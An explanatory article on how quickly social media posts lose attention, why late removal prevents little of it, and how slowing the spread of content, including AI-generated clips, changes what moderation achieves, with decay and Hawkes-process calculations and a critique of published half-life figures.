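# Engagement decay, late removal and speed limits on the spread of AI-generated content

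## How posts spread, fade and are removed

Engagement decay is the decline, over hours or days, in the attention that a social media post attracts. Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules and acting on them. Its standard remedy, deletion, can stop only the attention that a post has yet to receive, so engagement decay limits what moderation can achieve. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, found that Facebook's removals came late in the life of posts, and recommended research into slowing the spread of content as another approach. A "speed limit" is any measure that slows the spread of content without deleting it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, makes the problem harder because it lets one person keep producing new material with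 little effort, and moderation systems handle new material worst.

### One post, hour by hour

Suppose someone uses an AI video tool to make a realistic clip of a nonexistent fire at a city's main railway station and posts it at 8:00 on a Monday. The figures below are invented and smoother than any real post's would be.

| Time | Event | Engagement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:00 | Publication; an automated scan finds no violation | 0 |
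| Monday 9:00 | Followers are resharing the clip, and the platform has begun recommending it to strangers | 1,700 |
| Monday 13:00 | A viewer who works at the station files the first report | 7,000 |
| Monday 14:00 | The clip is waiting in a review queue | 8,000 |
| Monday 20:00 | Still waiting | 12,000 |
| Tuesday 8:00 | A reviewer decides that the clip breaks the rules, and the platform deletes it | 15,000 |

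Left alone, the clip would have ended with 16,000.

Engagement is the count of visible reactions to a post. For Facebook, Goldstein and colleagues add up the likes and other one-click reactions, the shares and the top-level comments. YouTube, TikTok and X show view counts publicly, but researchers have often had to use engagement in place of views for other kinds of post, such as ordinary Facebook posts. Engagement leaves out people who see a post but don't react to it. Reach is the number of different people who see a post, while impressions count every viewing, so someone who views a post three times adds three impressions but only one to the reach.

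The clip gains about 1,700 reactions in its first hour and about 120 in its last hour online. The decay curve plots this falling rate against time since posting. A post's half-life is the time it takes to collect half of its lifetime engagement, which is six hours for this clip. The prevented share is the part of a post's expected lifetime engagement that removal stops. Deleting the clip on Tuesday morning prevents the last 1,000 of an expected 16,000 reactions, a prevented share of about 6%.

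The removal delay, from publication to deletion, is 24 hours. The notice-to-action time, from the first report to the platform's decision, is 19 hours. If a reviewer had acted the instant the report came in, the notice-to-action time would have been zero, but the clip would still have had 7,000 reactions. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that platforms' transparency reports typically give notice-to-action times in aggregate. Those figures measure how responsive a platform is once someone has complained, but leave out how long the content was available before that.

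### Two routes to an audience

A post usually finds its first viewers among the people who follow the account. From there it can travel in two ways.

One way posts spread is by resharing from person to person. Followers pass a post to their own followers, some of whom pass it on again, forming a chain of reshares called a cascade. Early Facebook and Twitter had no reshare button, so a post went to an account's subscribers and mostly stopped there. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), distinguishes popularity from virality by the shape of the tree that reshares form. A president's post may collect thousands of reshares directly from the president's followers, which makes a wide, shallow tree. A post from an obscure account can reach the same total only if many people pass it on in turn, which makes a deep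 tree. Structural virality, the average number of steps between any two users in the tree, measures this difference. The difference also matters for speed limits, because a shallow tree depends on a single account while a deep one depends on the separate decisions of many strangers.

The other route is the platform's recommendation system, which chooses posts for each user by predicting which ones that user will engage with. "Engagement" here also includes signals that outsiders cannot see. According to Narayanan, Facebook's system used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, YouTube's used expected watch time, and TikTok's appeared to combine likes, comments and play time. Each time the system shows a post, it collects data on how one more person responded, so a clip that does well with its first viewers can quickly reach people with no connection to whoever posted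 it. The number of followers would not matter in a purely algorithmic feed. TikTok's For You feed comes close to that, while most other platforms mix the two routes. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the ranking code that X published in January 2026 combines posts from followed accounts with posts that machine learning picks from the rest of the platform.

Posts eventually stop spreading, whether through sharing or recommendation. A cascade stops growing when the people it reaches no longer pass it on. Recommendation systems favour recent posts, some much more heavily than others. Tech Policy Press' *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* includes timeliness among the four dimensions it uses to classify feeds. How long a post stays interesting also depends on its subject. A video about art history keeps its interest for years, while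 news of a fire is stale by the next day.

Deleting the original post normally also removes the platform's own reshares of it, but not copies that users have saved and uploaded again. Each of these copies is a new post with its own removal delay, unless the platform recognises it at upload.

### Checks before and after publication

TikTok's software checks uploads before anyone can watch them. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, describes two kinds of check. The first, matching, compares an upload with stored examples of forbidden material. For child sexual abuse imagery, these examples are hashes, digital fingerprints computed from known files, which TikTok takes from lists compiled by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation. TikTok also keeps a bank of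 audio clips to find altered versions of earlier violations. The second uses classifiers, machine-learning models that estimate from the images, words and sound whether an upload breaks a rule. When a classifier's confidence is high, the software removes the upload automatically, mainly in clear-cut cases such as nudity. Doubtful uploads go to a human moderator, and videos in which the software finds nothing go live.

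TikTok says that it identifies the vast majority of the content it removes before anyone has viewed or reported it. This claim is self-reported and covers only violations that the company eventually found. Still, it implies that delayed removal is a problem for the material that passes the first scan.

Something has to draw a reviewer's attention to the remaining posts. It may be a user's complaint, a suspicious pattern of interactions or a post's popularity. TikTok's systems, for example, may send videos with many views to moderators for another look. The post then joins a queue. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to violate a policy. This order is sensible, but it means that a clip like the one of the station has already spread by the time it nears the front. Reviewers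 may then have to check the post against national law as well as the platform's rules. Truong and colleagues note that this adds further delay and can end in either a worldwide deletion or a block in certain countries.

Platforms also choose how actively to search for violations. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would keep its proactive searches focused on illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on user reports for less severe ones. It restated this policy in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Under such a policy, the removal delay for a less severe violation includes the time it takes a viewer to notice and report it.

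New material tends to take this slower path because the fast one relies so heavily on resemblance to earlier content. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) says the company's software is very good at finding the same content, millions of times if necessary, but also describes a case it handles badly. A misleading image about public health circulates, and someone posts a screenshot of it that makes the same false claim but has a computer's menu bar along the top. A third version looks almost identical to the original, but two small changes of wording make its headline true. People can easily tell which versions are misleading. Software with a threshold loose enough to catch the screenshot also deletes the accurate version, while a stricter threshold misses the screenshot.

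A newly generated video is even harder to catch because there is no stored original to compare it with. A classifier can still catch it if the violation is visible in the file, so on a platform that bans all nudity, an AI-generated nude is no harder to remove than a nude photograph. A platform that permits nudity has to find out whether the person shown is real and consented. Similarly, it is impossible to tell from the video alone whether a station burned down on Monday. Provenance data, a record of a file's origin attached to the file, only partly helps. TikTok uses it to label AI-generated content automatically, but the label only identifies the clip's origin, and plenty of AI-generated video is harmless.

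The division between fast and slow moderation is changing. TikTok has started to use large language models in moderation, for example to extract the factual claims from a video so that moderators can assess them sooner. Meta is testing more advanced AI systems and will switch to them where they consistently outperform its existing methods, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026. Meta still reserves the most complex and consequential decisions for people, and TikTok still sends harmful misinformation to specialist moderators.

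### Where a speed limit can act

The spread of an AI-generated clip can be slowed at four points before it reaches a stranger's feed: the AI tool that makes it, the account that posts it, the user who reshares it, and the system that recommends it.

Limits on the tool and on the posting account are usually rate limits, which cap how many actions one account may take in a given time. When Gemini 3.1 was Google's current model, the company's published limits allowed 20 generated images a day without a paid plan and 1,000 on the most expensive plan. X allows an unverified account 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, and divides these allowances into smaller limits for intervals within the day. Google attributes its caps to demand and capacity, and X to strain on its systems; neither presents them as a safety measure. The caps do limit someone flooding a platform from one account, but they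 limit someone with a hundred accounts much less. They are useless against cases like the railway clip, whose maker needed only one video and one post.

Friction is any step or pause added before a person shares a post. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes steps that only distract users from steps that block sharing until they have done something, such as pass a short quiz. TikTok's guidelines provide for the distracting kind, a prompt to pause before sharing unconfirmed content. Twitter tested a more demanding step when it replaced the plain retweet with a "quote tweet", which required users to write a comment. WhatsApp's limit of forwarding to five contacts at a time falls between friction and a rate limit, since a determined user can forward the message again.

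A circuit breaker temporarily stops a recommendation system from amplifying fast-spreading content, usually until someone has reviewed it. Under a similar TikTok rule, a post is ineligible for the For You feed while fact-checkers are examining it. The same applies to realistic-looking content on matters of public importance that could mislead people, when TikTok has not yet confirmed whether it is AI-generated or heavily edited. The post stays up and followers can still find it. Doubt about the content triggers these holds, whereas a circuit breaker in the full sense would be triggered by speed, for instance when a clip passed some number of views in an hour.

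Demotion also acts on ranking, but only after the platform has decided that a post is a problem that does not call for deletion. The platform then shows the post to fewer people. Facebook does this by placing demoted posts lower in users' feeds than they would otherwise rank. Demotion can last indefinitely, whereas a circuit breaker ends when the reviewer reaches a decision. The person who posted may never learn of the demotion, because small audiences are common.

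These measures have different effects, which are easy to confuse. If the platform had halved the pace of the railway clip, giving it a half-life of 12 hours, the clip would have had 12,000 reactions instead of 15,000 when it was deleted on Tuesday morning. If nobody had ever reviewed it, it would still have reached 16,000, only later. Slowing a post this way gives reviewers more time, but reduces its total reactions only if they remove it. Friction can reduce the total even without review, because some users who see a prompt decide not to share, and people further along that branch of the cascade may never see the post. A rate limit caps the output of one account or one tool, but doesn't slow a single post or reduce its total.

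How much the timing of removal matters depends on the harm. A false report of a fire causes panic and jams emergency lines in the first hours, so deleting it the next day accomplishes almost nothing. A fake intimate image of a private person does harm for as long as others can find it, so even late removal helps, although some viewers will have saved copies by then. With mass-produced spam or scam posts, what happens to any one post may matter far less than how fast new ones arrive. Fast removal and slowing the spread also have drawbacks. Truong and colleagues warn that very fast removal may mean more wrongful deletions, and holding back unconfirmed footage of a station fire would also delay footage of a real one. The question is for which harms the timing of removal decides the outcome, and whether slowing the spread would change that outcome.

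## The mathematics of late removal and slower spread

The railway clip loses half of its remaining future every six hours. Deleting it after 24 hours, or four half-lives, therefore prevents one sixteenth of its reactions. This steady fading is exponential decay, and for any post that follows it

prevented share = 2^(−D/h)

where D is the removal delay and h is the half-life. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quote a half-life of 105 minutes for Facebook posts from an outside compilation. A removal delay of 21 hours is 12 of those half-lives, so removal would prevent 1/4,096 of a post's engagement, or about 0.02%. If the platform slowed the post tenfold, its half-life would be 17.5 hours. The same 21 hours would then be only 1.2 half-lives, and removal would prevent about 44%.

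The prevented share depends only on the ratio of D to h. Slowing a post's spread tenfold therefore raises the prevented share as much as deleting the post ten times sooner, which in this case means after two hours and six minutes. That makes slowing attractive to a platform whose reviewers cannot work any faster.

The calculation assumes that slower spread leaves the removal delay unchanged, which is doubtful when detection depends on viewers. In the railway example, the first report came after 7,000 reactions. At half the pace, the clip would reach 7,000 reactions at about 18:00 instead of 13:00, so the first report would probably come five hours later. With the same 19 hours from report to decision, the platform would delete the clip at 13:00 on Tuesday, after 13,000 reactions, compared with 12,000 in the earlier estimate, which kept the deletion at 8:00. Slower spread can reduce the number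 of reactions during review, but the 7,000 before the first report would still happen, so the prevented share could never exceed 56%.

### When removal delays vary

No platform removes every post after the same delay. A simple assumption is that a violating post has the same chance of removal in every minute that it is online. Delays then follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. Truong and colleagues found that this curve fits the removal records of five platforms reasonably well for short delays, but the records contain more very long delays than it predicts. If the mean delay is T, the average prevented share is

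1 / (1 + 0.693 T/h)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. One way to understand the formula is as a race. Each reaction that a post would eventually receive has its own arrival time, and removal prevents the reaction only by coming first. The formula gives the probability that it does.

With a mean delay of 21 hours and a half-life of 105 minutes, removal prevents about 11% of engagement, more than 400 times the 0.02% prevented with a fixed delay of 21 hours. The difference comes from the few posts that are removed quickly. About 8% of posts are removed within the first 105 minutes, and they account for 54% of the engagement prevented, while the 22% removed within five and a quarter hours account for 90%.

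Varied removal delays prevent more engagement than a uniform delay with the same mean, because the prevented share falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the delay grows. Removing one post after one hour instead of 21 prevents much more engagement, while removing another after 41 hours instead of 21 loses almost nothing. A platform that deleted half of its violating posts after one hour and half after 41 hours would also have a mean delay of 21 hours, but would prevent about 34% of engagement. Mean delay is therefore a poor guide to what removal achieves, especially if a few posts that stay online for months raise it. The share of posts removed within the first few half-lives is much more informative.

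Slowing spread also produces a smaller proportional gain when delays vary. With exponentially distributed delays, a tenfold slowdown raises the prevented share from 11% to 55%. This fivefold increase is large, but the fixed-delay formula gives a factor of about 1,800.

### A model of posts that cause further posts

The formulas so far treat a post as a single source of attention. In a cascade, each reshare attracts responses of its own, so removing a post early also prevents the later posts that it would have caused. Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu modelled this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use the same kind of model for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here an event is a post, and the posts that it directly causes are its offspring. The expected rate of new posts at time t is

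λ(t) = μ + the sum, over all earlier posts i, of φ(t − t_i; m_i)

The background rate μ covers posts that people make spontaneously. The function φ, called the kernel, is the rate at which one earlier post causes new ones. It depends on the time since that post, t − t_i, and on how many followers its author has, m_i. Schneider and Rizoiu use a power-law kernel:

φ(τ; m) = κ m^β (τ + c)^(−(1+θ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
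|---|---|---|
| τ | Time since the earlier post | Varies |
| m | Follower count of the account that posted it | Follows a power law with exponent α = 2.016 |
| κ | Quality of the post | Estimated from data |
| β | How strongly the follower count affects the response | Estimated from data |
| c | Short wait before users respond | Fixed at 30 seconds |
| θ | How fast users forget the post | Estimated from data |

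The follower-count distribution comes from *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016), by Swapnil Mishra, Rizoiu and Lexing Xie. Under exponential decay, the rate halves over each interval of a fixed length. Under a power law, once τ is much larger than c, the rate falls by a fixed factor each time τ doubles. It falls by the same proportion between one hour and two as between one month and two, so a power law has a long tail of late responses.

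Adding up the kernel over all time, and averaging over follower counts, gives the reproduction number:

n* = κ × (α − 1)/(α − β − 1) × 1/(θ c^θ)

Schneider and Rizoiu call this the "potential harm" of a post and compare it to the basic reproduction number of a disease. If it is below 1, the cascade eventually dies out. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) derives the expected size of such a cascade by adding up the posts in each generation. One original post has n* offspring on average, these have n* × n* offspring between them, and so on. Including the original, the sum is 1/(1 − n*), so a cascade with n* = 0.75 has four posts on average.

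Timing is easier to handle separately from size. *Describing and Predicting Online Items with Reshare Cascades* (2020) gives the power-law kernel in a form that adds up to 1:

g(τ) = θ c^θ (τ + c)^(−(1+θ))

Multiplying g by n* gives the average response to a post. It follows that the share of direct offspring still to come at time Δ is

S = (c/(c + Δ))^θ

Setting S to one half gives the paper's half-life formula, h = c(2^(1/θ) − 1). This half-life covers only a post's direct offspring, and the cascade as a whole takes longer to reach its halfway point.

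Suppose now that the platform deletes each harmful post at time Δ after its publication. The post then has only nΔ = n* × (1 − S) offspring, and the expected size of the cascade falls from 1/(1 − n*) to 1/(1 − nΔ). The proportional fall is what Schneider and Rizoiu call harm reduction:

harm reduction = (n* − nΔ)/(1 − nΔ)

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated the parameters from tweets posted between July and December 2022. One set contained 278,899 posts with the hashtag #americafirst or #americansfirst, and the other contained 479,051 posts with #climatescam. They assumed that the harmful and harmless posts in each set spread in the same way. They chose a removal time of 24 hours because they read EU law as requiring it, although Truong and colleagues say that the law sets no precise deadline. They did not observe any removals, so their results are calculations from the fitted model. These calculations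 are easy to reproduce from the published medians.

| Removal at 24 hours | #americafirst | #climatescam |
|---|---|---|
| Median n* | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Median half-life | 13.97 minutes | 7.48 minutes |
| θ, from the half-life formula | 0.206 | 0.250 |
| Direct offspring still to come (S) | 19.4% | 13.6% |
| Offspring before removal (nΔ) | 0.355 | 0.648 |
| Harm reduction, recalculated | 13.2% | 29.0% |
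| Harm reduction, published | 13.29% | 29.18% |

The small differences are about as large as rounding in the medians would produce. Harm reductions varied widely between individual discussions, from 15% to 50% for #climatescam. Rizoiu and Schneider use the top of that range in a plain-language article about the work, writing that removal after 24 hours could still cut harmful offspring by up to 50%.

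Surprisingly, removal reduces harm more for #climatescam than for #americafirst, even though #climatescam posts get their responses faster. Its higher n* outweighs its shorter half-life, because each offspring prevented would have had more offspring of its own. The paper therefore advises trusted flaggers, the expert organisations that report illegal content under EU law, to concentrate on posts with an n* above 0.8. To reduce harm by 20%, a platform would have to delete #americafirst posts within 2.22 hours, but would have more than 24 hours for #climatescam. At the medians, the formula gives about seven days.

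### How much depends on the long tail

A seven-day allowance can still reduce harm from posts with a half-life under eight minutes because engagement has a power-law tail. In the fitted curve for #americafirst, half of a post's direct offspring arrive within 14 minutes, but it takes 25 days for 90% to arrive and nearly 5,000 years for 99%. For #climatescam, it takes about three and a half days for 90% to arrive and more than 90 years for 99%. The harm-reduction formula includes all of these late offspring, so its result is not very sensitive to delay. Deleting posts after one hour would reduce harm by 23% and 47% for the two hashtags, and deleting them after a week would still reduce it by 9% and 20%.

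These figures, and those below for variants of the model, are worked examples that do not appear in the paper. If exponential decay replaces the power law and each hashtag keeps its n* and half-life, removal at 24 hours has virtually no benefit, because 24 hours is 103 half-lives for #americafirst and 193 for #climatescam. A milder variant keeps the power law but assumes that no post has any direct offspring more than a week after publication. Removal at 24 hours then prevents about 4% for #americafirst and 11% for #climatescam, or 5% and 15% if the earlier offspring are scaled up to keep n* the same.

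Independent evidence also supports a long tail. *SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) studied how long Twitter users took to retweet posts from accounts with very large followings. The rate was roughly constant for five minutes and then followed a power law with θ = 0.242. On that curve, about 20% of direct retweets come after 24 hours, close to the 19% for #americafirst. The curve is based on only 15 tweets from 2011. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) examined daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos and found hundreds of thousands of bursts of attention that faded as a power law. Most videos had no such burst, and videos may hold interest longer than tweets.

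Other evidence suggests that the fitted tail is too heavy. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly checked the impression counts of tweets and found that about 95% of them gained no relevant number of new impressions after 24 hours. A tweet that nobody sees has no further offspring. The remaining 5% could still matter a lot if they include the most widely shared tweets. People also keep posting about climate change for their own reasons, and the model may count some of those posts as late responses to old ones, which would make the fitted tail heavier.

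Interest in a subject also fades. Kobayashi and Lambiotte (2016), in *TiDeH*, took 738 tweets with at least 2,000 retweets each and estimated how readily people passed them on in successive four-hour windows. This "infectious rate" declined over time, often with a daily rhythm. Their model keeps a power law for users' reaction times but multiplies it by an infectious rate that decays exponentially with the age of the original tweet. After a day of observation, its predictions had a median error of 1.6 retweets per hour, compared with 5.6 for a standard Hawkes model with a constant rate. The decay matters for late removal because, if the #americafirst kernel also fades exponentially with a time constant of two days, the share of a post's direct offspring still to come after 24 hours falls from 19% to about 2.5%.

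In *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020), a team mostly from Meta, used an exponential kernel instead of a power law to predict views of public Facebook posts. The median error was 57%, compared with 70% for a version of Zhao and colleagues' power-law model. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the kernel, because the Meta model also used 1,889 features of the post, the page and users' reactions. It does show that good predictions do not require a power law.

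The tail matters just as much for the simple formula at the start of this section. Goldstein and colleagues found that Facebook posts collect 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. With a half-life of 105 minutes, exponential decay would bring them to 90% in less than six hours, so an exponential curve cannot fit both figures. A power-law curve fitted to both leaves about 13% of engagement still to come after 21 hours, compared with 0.02% for the exponential. The two figures come from different datasets, so 13% is only a rough estimate. After a tenfold slowdown, the power-law and exponential curves almost agree, at 46% and 44% respectively. The share of engagement that removal prevents after slowing is therefore fairly certain, but the improvement over removal without slowing depends on the tail, which few studies have measured well.

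### How much depends on removing the descendants

The harm-reduction formula also assumes that the platform finds every harmful descendant of a post and deletes each one at time Δ after its own publication. If the platform deletes only the original, that post still has nΔ offspring, but each of them starts a full cascade of 1/(1 − n*) posts. The harm reduction then simplifies to n* − nΔ, which is 8.5% for #americafirst and 10.2% for #climatescam. For #climatescam, nearly two-thirds of the benefit calculated under the original assumption came from removing the descendants.

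| Removal at 24 hours | #americafirst | #climatescam |
|---|---|---|
| Every harmful post removed on time | 13.2% | 29.0% |
| Original removed, and half of its descendants | 11.0% | 21.2% |
| Original removed, descendants left up | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Every harmful post removed, no offspring after a week | 4.4% | 11.2% |
| Original only, and no offspring after a week | 2.8% | 3.9% |

All of these percentages count the original post as part of the cascade, although removal comes too late to prevent its publication. The paper describes harm reduction in words as the percentage of harmful offspring avoided, which would exclude the original. Excluding it would change the first row to 30% and 39%, which is more favourable to removal. The third row would become 19% and 14%, so deleting only the original would reduce harm by a smaller percentage for the more viral hashtag. The advice to concentrate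 on the most viral posts therefore depends on the platform's ability to find their descendants.

How realistic that is depends on the type of descendant. The platform's own reshares disappear with the original, so removal works better on them than the formula assumes. A reshare made 20 hours after the original lasts only four hours instead of 24. The platform has to find other descendants one by one, including re-uploaded copies, new posts that repeat a false claim in other words, and a second AI-generated video of the same invented event. The Twitter data covered posts under a hashtag, including some that only joined the discussion, and deleting one of these leaves the others up.

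The paper's 24 hours also start at publication, whereas a legal deadline would normally start when someone reports the post. Adding a day for someone to notice the post lowers the published scenario's figures only to about 12% and 26%, but the drop is small because of the long tail.

### Slowing a cascade without shrinking it

A speed limit can change the timing of a cascade, its size, or both. In this model, multiplying c by ten while keeping θ and n* fixed changes only the timing. Every response takes ten times as long, and the half-lives rise to 140 and 75 minutes. With removal at 24 hours, harm reduction increases from 13% to about 20% for #americafirst and from 29% to about 42% for #climatescam. As with the exponential formula, the platform would get the same reductions at the original pace by removing every post at 2.4 hours.

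These gains are modest compared with the jump from 0.02% to 44% under exponential decay, again because of the long tail. Even a late removal can still prevent much of the engagement, so extra time helps less. Anyone who argues that late removal still works because of the long tail should therefore expect less benefit from slowing the spread.

Without removal, slower spread leaves the total unchanged, as it did for the railway clip, because the expected cascade size, 1/(1 − n*), does not depend on how long each step takes.

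The exception is content that people lose interest in as time passes, however slowly it spreads, such as news of a fire. Suppose that responses to a post would arrive with half-life h, but that people's willingness to respond also halves after every period F. If both declines are exponential, the share of direct responses that survive is F/(F + h). When F is 24 hours, raising h from 105 minutes to 17.5 hours reduces this share from 93% to 58%, so the post loses 38% of its direct responses without any review. When F is six hours, the loss is 67%. A fake intimate image or a scam advertisement may attract as much interest next month as today, in which case slowing its spread achieves almost nothing on its own.

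It is uncertain how far real posts behave like this. Kobayashi and Lambiotte give two explanations for the decline they measured. One is that information keeps ageing however slowly a post travels. The other is that a growing cascade uses up the followers who might be interested. A slower cascade would use up those followers more slowly too, so slowing it would not reduce the total through this part of the decline.

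Users may also miss a post entirely instead of seeing it later. The formula for n* includes c, so multiplying c by ten while keeping n* fixed requires a higher κ. If κ stays the same, the formula represents early responses that are lost rather than delayed, and n* falls from 0.44 to 0.27 for #americafirst and from 0.75 to 0.42 for #climatescam. Cascades shrink by 23% and 57%, respectively, even without any removal. A temporary hold on recommendations probably falls between the two cases, because some people who would have seen a clip in the morning will see it in the evening, while others will have a feed full of newer material by then.

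### Shrinking the cascade

Lowering n* directly means each post causes fewer others. A small cut applies in every generation, so its effect grows with the reach of the cascade.

| n* | Expected posts per cascade | After a 10% cut in n* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4.00 | 3.08 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 5.26 | 47% |

For #climatescam, cutting n* by 24% without removing any posts would shrink the cascade as much as slowing it tenfold and then deleting every harmful post after 24 hours. For #americafirst, the equivalent cut is 31%.

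A lower n* also makes cascades end sooner. Haimovich and colleagues show that, with an exponential kernel, the whole cascade's decay rate equals the decay rate of responses to a single post multiplied by (1 − n*). At n* = 0.75, the cascade fades four times more slowly than the responses to one post. After a 10% cut in n*, it fades only about three times more slowly. Power-law cascades also outlast the responses to their individual posts. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* shows that when n* is close to 1, a cascade's response fades with exponent 1 − θ for a long period, whereas the response to a single post fades with exponent 1 + θ.

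Friction can make removal look less effective because the cascade ends sooner. If a platform cuts n* for #climatescam by 10% and deletes every harmful post after 24 hours, the expected cascade falls from 4.0 posts to 2.4, a reduction of 40%. Removal's own contribution, measured against the smaller cascade, falls from 29% to 22%. A platform that judged its moderation by this prevented share alone would record a decline, even though fewer harmful posts were circulating.

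The formula 1/(1 − n*) applies only when n* is below 1. If a very viral message has an n* of 3 and a limit halves it to 1.5, the message still spreads until it runs out of new people to reach, just more slowly. WhatsApp's limit of five forwards at a time may work this way. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) used an epidemic model with data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits delayed misinformation significantly but did not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups. For such content, a sharing limit mainly delays the spread, so its value again depends on whether anyone removes the message in the meantime.

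How much a measure lowers n* depends on where it acts. A prompt that persuades one in ten would-be sharers to stop lowers n* by 10% if it appears at every step of the cascade and people, not recommendations, spread the post. A cascade with n* = 0.75 then shrinks by 23%. If the prompt appears only to those who share the original, later generations continue as before and the cascade shrinks by 7.5%. If the prompt appears at every step but a recommendation system supplies half of the new audience, n* falls by only about 5% and the cascade shrinks by 13%.

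## Measurements of how quickly attention fades

The 105-minute half-life used in the calculations above originally comes from a table that Scott Graffius, a project-management consultant, first published in 2018 and updates most years. Schneider and Rizoiu's paper, a World Economic Forum article on digital safety and a French Ministry of Culture guide all refer to his work. The current figures below come from Graffius's *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (2026) and the older ones from the 2025 edition.

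| Platform | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| TikTok | – | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| X | 24 minutes | 49 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 81 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Reddit | – | 155 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Instagram | 20.0 hours | 19.0 hours | 18.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24.0 hours | 23.8 hours | 23.2 hours |
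| YouTube | 8.8 days | 9.7 days | 10.6 days |
| Pinterest | 3.8 months | 3.9 months | 4.0 months |

These figures measure engagement, not views. Graffius says the latest ones are based on more than 5.6 million posts from 2025, which he gathered from platforms' data interfaces, commercial datasets, research databases and other sources. His note on methods gives no formula, no number of posts for each platform and no margin of error. He usually calls the figures averages but in one place refers to medians, and the two can differ a lot. The figures are also implausibly precise. He gives the one for blogs, which is about two years, to the nearest minute (1,068,305 minutes).

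Calculating a half-life requires a post's lifetime engagement, which is hard to measure on slower platforms. After four months, a typical Pinterest post still has half of its engagement to come. Graffius's data end in December 2025, and he does not explain how he estimated engagement after that date.

Without error ranges, it is hard to know whether posts on X really last twice as long as they did three years ago. Such changes affect estimates of the share of engagement that removal prevents. If engagement decays exponentially and every post is removed after 21 hours, replacing a half-life of 105 minutes with the current 86 cuts that share from 0.024% to 0.004%. If removal delays follow an exponential distribution with the same mean, the share falls only from 11% to 9%.

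The "0 minutes" for TikTok is not a usable measurement. By Graffius's definition, it means that a video collects half of its lifetime likes, comments and shares at the moment of publication, before anyone has had time to watch it. Even if the figure is rounded, half of all engagement would have to arrive within 30 seconds. The 2025 edition wrongly describes TikTok videos as disappearing after a short time. The 2026 edition corrects the description but keeps the zero. Perhaps many of the videos in the sample had no engagement, but such videos have no half-life. Taken literally, the zero would imply that no removal on TikTok, however fast, could prevent anything.

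### View counts on Twitter and YouTube

Twitter began showing view counts on all tweets in December 2022. On 6 January 2023, Pfeffer and colleagues picked ten random minutes and collected the original tweets from one second of each, 22,144 in total. They read the view counts 99 times over about half an hour. For a second sample of about 5,000 tweets, they took 1,000 readings over 11 hours and another after 24 hours.

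The median tweet reached half of its 24-hour views after 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because a minority of tweets took much longer. On average, views arrived fastest 72 seconds after posting. The median tweet's view count grew by a factor of 3.75 between the 20th minute and the end of the first day, so roughly 27% of the day's views came in the first 20 minutes.

View counts from the third day are more informative about late removal. About 30% of tweets had gained no views since the first day, 36% had gained up to 10%, 29% had gained between 10% and 50%, and 5.5% had gained more. The finding that about 95% of tweets gained no relevant number of views after 24 hours is therefore true only if gains of up to 50% count as irrelevant. A tweet whose count rises by 50% gets a third of its three-day views after the first day. For about a third of tweets, deletion at 24 hours would have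 prevented at least 9% of their views by day three. This partly supports the long tail in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, but it is far from proof that the tail lasts for months.

The study describes ordinary tweets, which have tiny audiences. The median tweet in the first sample had seven views after half an hour, and only about 0.5% had more than 1,000. These averages count every tweet equally, but most of the harm probably comes from the few that reach very large audiences, and their curves may differ.

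*Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer, 2025) applied the same 24-hour definition to 48,406 news videos from 624 channels in 75 countries. The median video took six hours to collect half of its first-day views, and the mean was 7.3 hours. National averages ranged from four hours in Malta and Taiwan to 15 in Saudi Arabia. A video that gained views at a constant rate would take 12 hours, so the Saudi videos typically gained more views in their second 12 hours than in their first.

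A platform could partly predict which videos will fade fast. Sargsyan and colleagues excluded the middle 40% of videos and trained a model to separate those that drew attention early from those that drew it late, using features such as the country, the channel's output and the hour of publication. The model was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 71% for a guess based only on the channel's average. Reviewers could use such predictions to check the fastest-fading videos first.

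The half-lives in the next table differ so much largely because they measure different things.

| Platform and source | What counts | Counted until | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Graffius | Engagement | End of the post's life | 52 minutes |
| Twitter, Pfeffer and colleagues | Views | 24 hours | 79.5 minutes (median) |
| Twitter, Schneider and Rizoiu | Posts directly caused by one post | No end (fitted curve) | 7 and 14 minutes (medians for two hashtags) |
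| YouTube, Graffius | Engagement | End of the video's life | 10.6 days |
| YouTube news, Sargsyan and colleagues | Views | 24 hours | 6 hours (median) |

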